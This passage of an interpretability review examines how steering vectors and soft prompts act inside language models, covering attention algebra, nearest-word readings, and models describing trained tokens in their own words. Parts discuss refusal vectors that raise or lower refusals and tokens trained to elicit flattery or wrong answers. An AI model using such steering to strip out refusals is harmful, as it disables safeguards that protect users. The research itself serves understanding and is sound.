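The last term is the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels it. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding one vector to all keys leaves the attention weights unchanged. Only $d\cdot k_j$, the term produced by the change in the query, can redistribute attention. The argument is exact only where the added vector is the same at every position, and normalisation and later layers disturb that uniformity.

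Cheng and colleagues also converted what each head adds, the equivalent of $rW^V$ multiplied by the head's output matrix, into word scores. Converted directly, one steering vector for Gemma gave meaningless top words, such as a Finnish heading for a list of sources. After passing through head 1 of layer 16, the same vector gave "prohibition" and "forbidding". These readings are suggestive, but they selected the displayed words from each head's top 20.

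Their other result eases the earlier worry that an explanation of one learned vector may not hold for another that does the same job. They obtained refusal vectors in three ways. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector also worked for the others. All three vectors acted at the same layer on the same behaviour, so this may not extend to vectors placed elsewhere.

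Attention patterns can matter much more in other models. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Copying only the attention weights from a steered run into an unsteered one raised the number of correct answers in a looped model called Ouro from 0 to 248 out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering. In a second model, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% under full steering. Weak effects on attention found with one vector and model therefore cannot be assumed for others.

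### Why input tokens are different

A soft token's contribution to a head's output, $a\,v_0$, vanishes as its attention weight $a$ falls to zero. For example, the GPT-OSS mathematics prompt in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* lost nearly all of its effect when no other token could attend to it. A steering vector added everywhere, however, contributes the same amount regardless of the weights.

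The later part of the process probably does carry over. Once attention has copied a soft token's value vector into the residual streams of many positions, MLP layers can act on it there much as they would on a steering vector. Freezing attention weights would be a less natural test, though, because a run without the soft token has no weights for its position. The weights would have to come from a run with a norm-matched random token in its place.

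Zhu and Zhu (2026) worked out in *One Token Can Be Enough* when changing an existing token has the same effect on a head as adding a prompt token. Before the softmax divides by the total, each token has a weight of $e^{\text{score}}$. Suppose an existing token has a weight of 1 and a value of 4, and an added token has a weight of 3 and a value of 20. A single token with a weight of 4 and a value of $(1 \times 4 + 3 \times 20)/4 = 16$ would contribute exactly the same as the two together. They prove that, under a mild condition on the head's matrices, some steering vector gives the existing token this combined weight and value.

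The match holds for one query and a limited family of others. If a different position's query gave the two tokens weights of 2 and 1, the replacement would need a value of about 9.3, but its value would still be 16. Zhu and Zhu show that the possible error grows as queries move away from the matching family. In their experiments, more prompt tokens generally made the match worse. One steering vector is therefore a poor candidate to replace a 256-token soft prompt that thousands of different response tokens attend to.

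### Nearest words

The oldest way to interpret a soft token is to look up the real words whose embeddings lie closest to it. Lester and colleagues did this for T5 and found groups of words with similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors had no such groups. Soft prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions of which about 20% concern nature or science, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" nearby. However, the nearest words made no sense when read in order.

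The tidy groups may partly reflect where training started. Lester and colleagues usually started each soft token at the embedding of a real word, whose neighbours form a tidy group before any training. Comparing the trained tokens with their starting vectors would have been more informative than comparing them with random vectors. The answer labels also turned up near soft tokens that had started from random numbers, which is better evidence of learning because training must have moved those tokens towards the labels.

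*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* shows that trained soft-prompt vectors can remain closer to their starting word than to any other, even after moving far from it. In soft prompts for six models, 84 to 100% of the vectors still had their starting word as the nearest one. In five of these models, the median cosine similarity to the starting word was only 0.25 to 0.34.

The two findings are compatible because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are typically nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. A vector can therefore lose most of its resemblance to its starting word and still resemble that word more than any other.

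In the sixth model, GPT-OSS, training barely changed the direction of the vectors, which kept a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting words. But the mathematics prompt had almost no effect before training, so nearly all of its usefulness came from changes that left its nearest words the same.

The words nearest to a soft prompt can contradict the task it was trained for. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that the nearest words can spell out an arbitrary text, such as the definition of a different task, while the prompt's accuracy stays within 2% of the best soft prompt of the same length.

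### Training for readable prompts

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, separate two requirements for a readable prompt. It is faithful if replacing the vectors with their nearest words preserves what they do, which one can measure by the change in the vectors, the outputs or the accuracy. It is scrutable if a person can understand the words. As a stand-in for human judgement, they used perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable:

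$$\text{Perplexity}(P_1,\dots,P_L) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(P_i \mid P_{<i})\right)$$

A prompt made only of real words is automatically faithful, so Patel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for such prompts, rewarding both accuracy and low perplexity. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative using a small version of GPT-2.

| Reward | Accuracy | Five-word prompt found |
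|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and low perplexity | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Low perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

The table supports a tradeoff between accuracy and low perplexity, which is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that interpretability and performance are fundamentally in tension. The second prompt is ten points less accurate than the first and no easier to understand. With fifteen words, the search lowered perplexity by repeating "Manager", which is predictable but meaningless.

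Their test of ordinary soft prompts is even weaker. On BoolQ, a small T5 model scored 62% with a soft prompt and 38% without one. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model answered "no" to every question without the prompt and "yes" to every question with it.

### Asking the model what a token means

A language model can also describe a soft token in its own words. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) copies the internal vectors at a soft prompt's positions into placeholder positions of a second prompt that asks for a description. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method because it trains the soft token as a new word that can appear in any sentence.

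Hewitt and colleagues froze Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained the embedding of one new word for each of seven behaviours. Every training question ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. Training made answers with the behaviour more probable and the model's usual answers less probable. They then asked the model what each new word meant. For a word trained to produce wrong answers, the model described "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although training had included no descriptions.

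Such a description could be a guess, so they tested it by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. If $x$ is the resulting score for the behaviour, the share of the effect reproduced is

$$\frac{x - \text{score without the word}}{\text{score of the training answers} - \text{score without the word}}$$

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
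| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that people would see as unrelated but that reliably produce the same behaviour in models. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produces one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

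Many synonyms seem to come from the starting word, just as nearest words do. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Asking for an "accurate" answer reproduced 27% of the short-answer effect, which makes the 57% for "identical" less impressive.

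The long descriptions perform much better, but they are only partly the model's own account of itself. Gemma answered twelve questions about the new word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into a prompt. The questions included the trained request, so the answers could display the behaviour as well as describe it. For example, Gemini might infer "be brief" from a set of very short replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with "like", where Gemini may have inferred the behaviour from how often Gemma used the word.

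A high score doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but perhaps not in the same way as the answers in the training data.

A useful control is to repeat the whole procedure without the soft token. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) did this for a model that finds objects in images. The model described objects with a soft prompt in place, and a second step condensed the descriptions into a written prompt. The soft prompt added an average of only 0.3 points compared with the control, although some datasets benefited more, so most of the written prompt's value came from the rest of the procedure.

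### Three different questions

These methods answer different questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others open.

| Learned vector | What carries the effect | What changes in the output | Can words replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Word scores, with no attention or MLP after it | More answers begin with "To" | Mostly: starting with "To" gives about 75% of the gain |
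| Refusal vector | Mainly value vectors and MLP layers | More or fewer refusals | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS mathematics prompt | Attention to the prompt, in unidentified heads | More questioning and checking | Three handwritten instructions failed |
| New word for one-sentence answers | Not tested | Shorter answers | Yes: a description gives 98% of the effect |

A paraphrase is the most useful answer for someone who wants to know what a soft token will do, and it requires no access to the model's internals once the token is trained. But the model may process the paraphrase differently from the token. For example, the new word for one-sentence answers and its description could work through separate heads without changing the 98% figure.

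Knowing which component a vector acts through doesn't by itself identify the behaviour it produces. The refusal vector acts through value vectors, but that route would look much the same for many other behaviours.

A paraphrase would be most valuable for the mathematics prompt, but nobody has published the model's own description of it. The student model could answer Hewitt and colleagues' questionnaire with the soft prompt in place, and again without it as a control. Researchers could then test both descriptions on new problems and measure accuracy as well as KL divergence.
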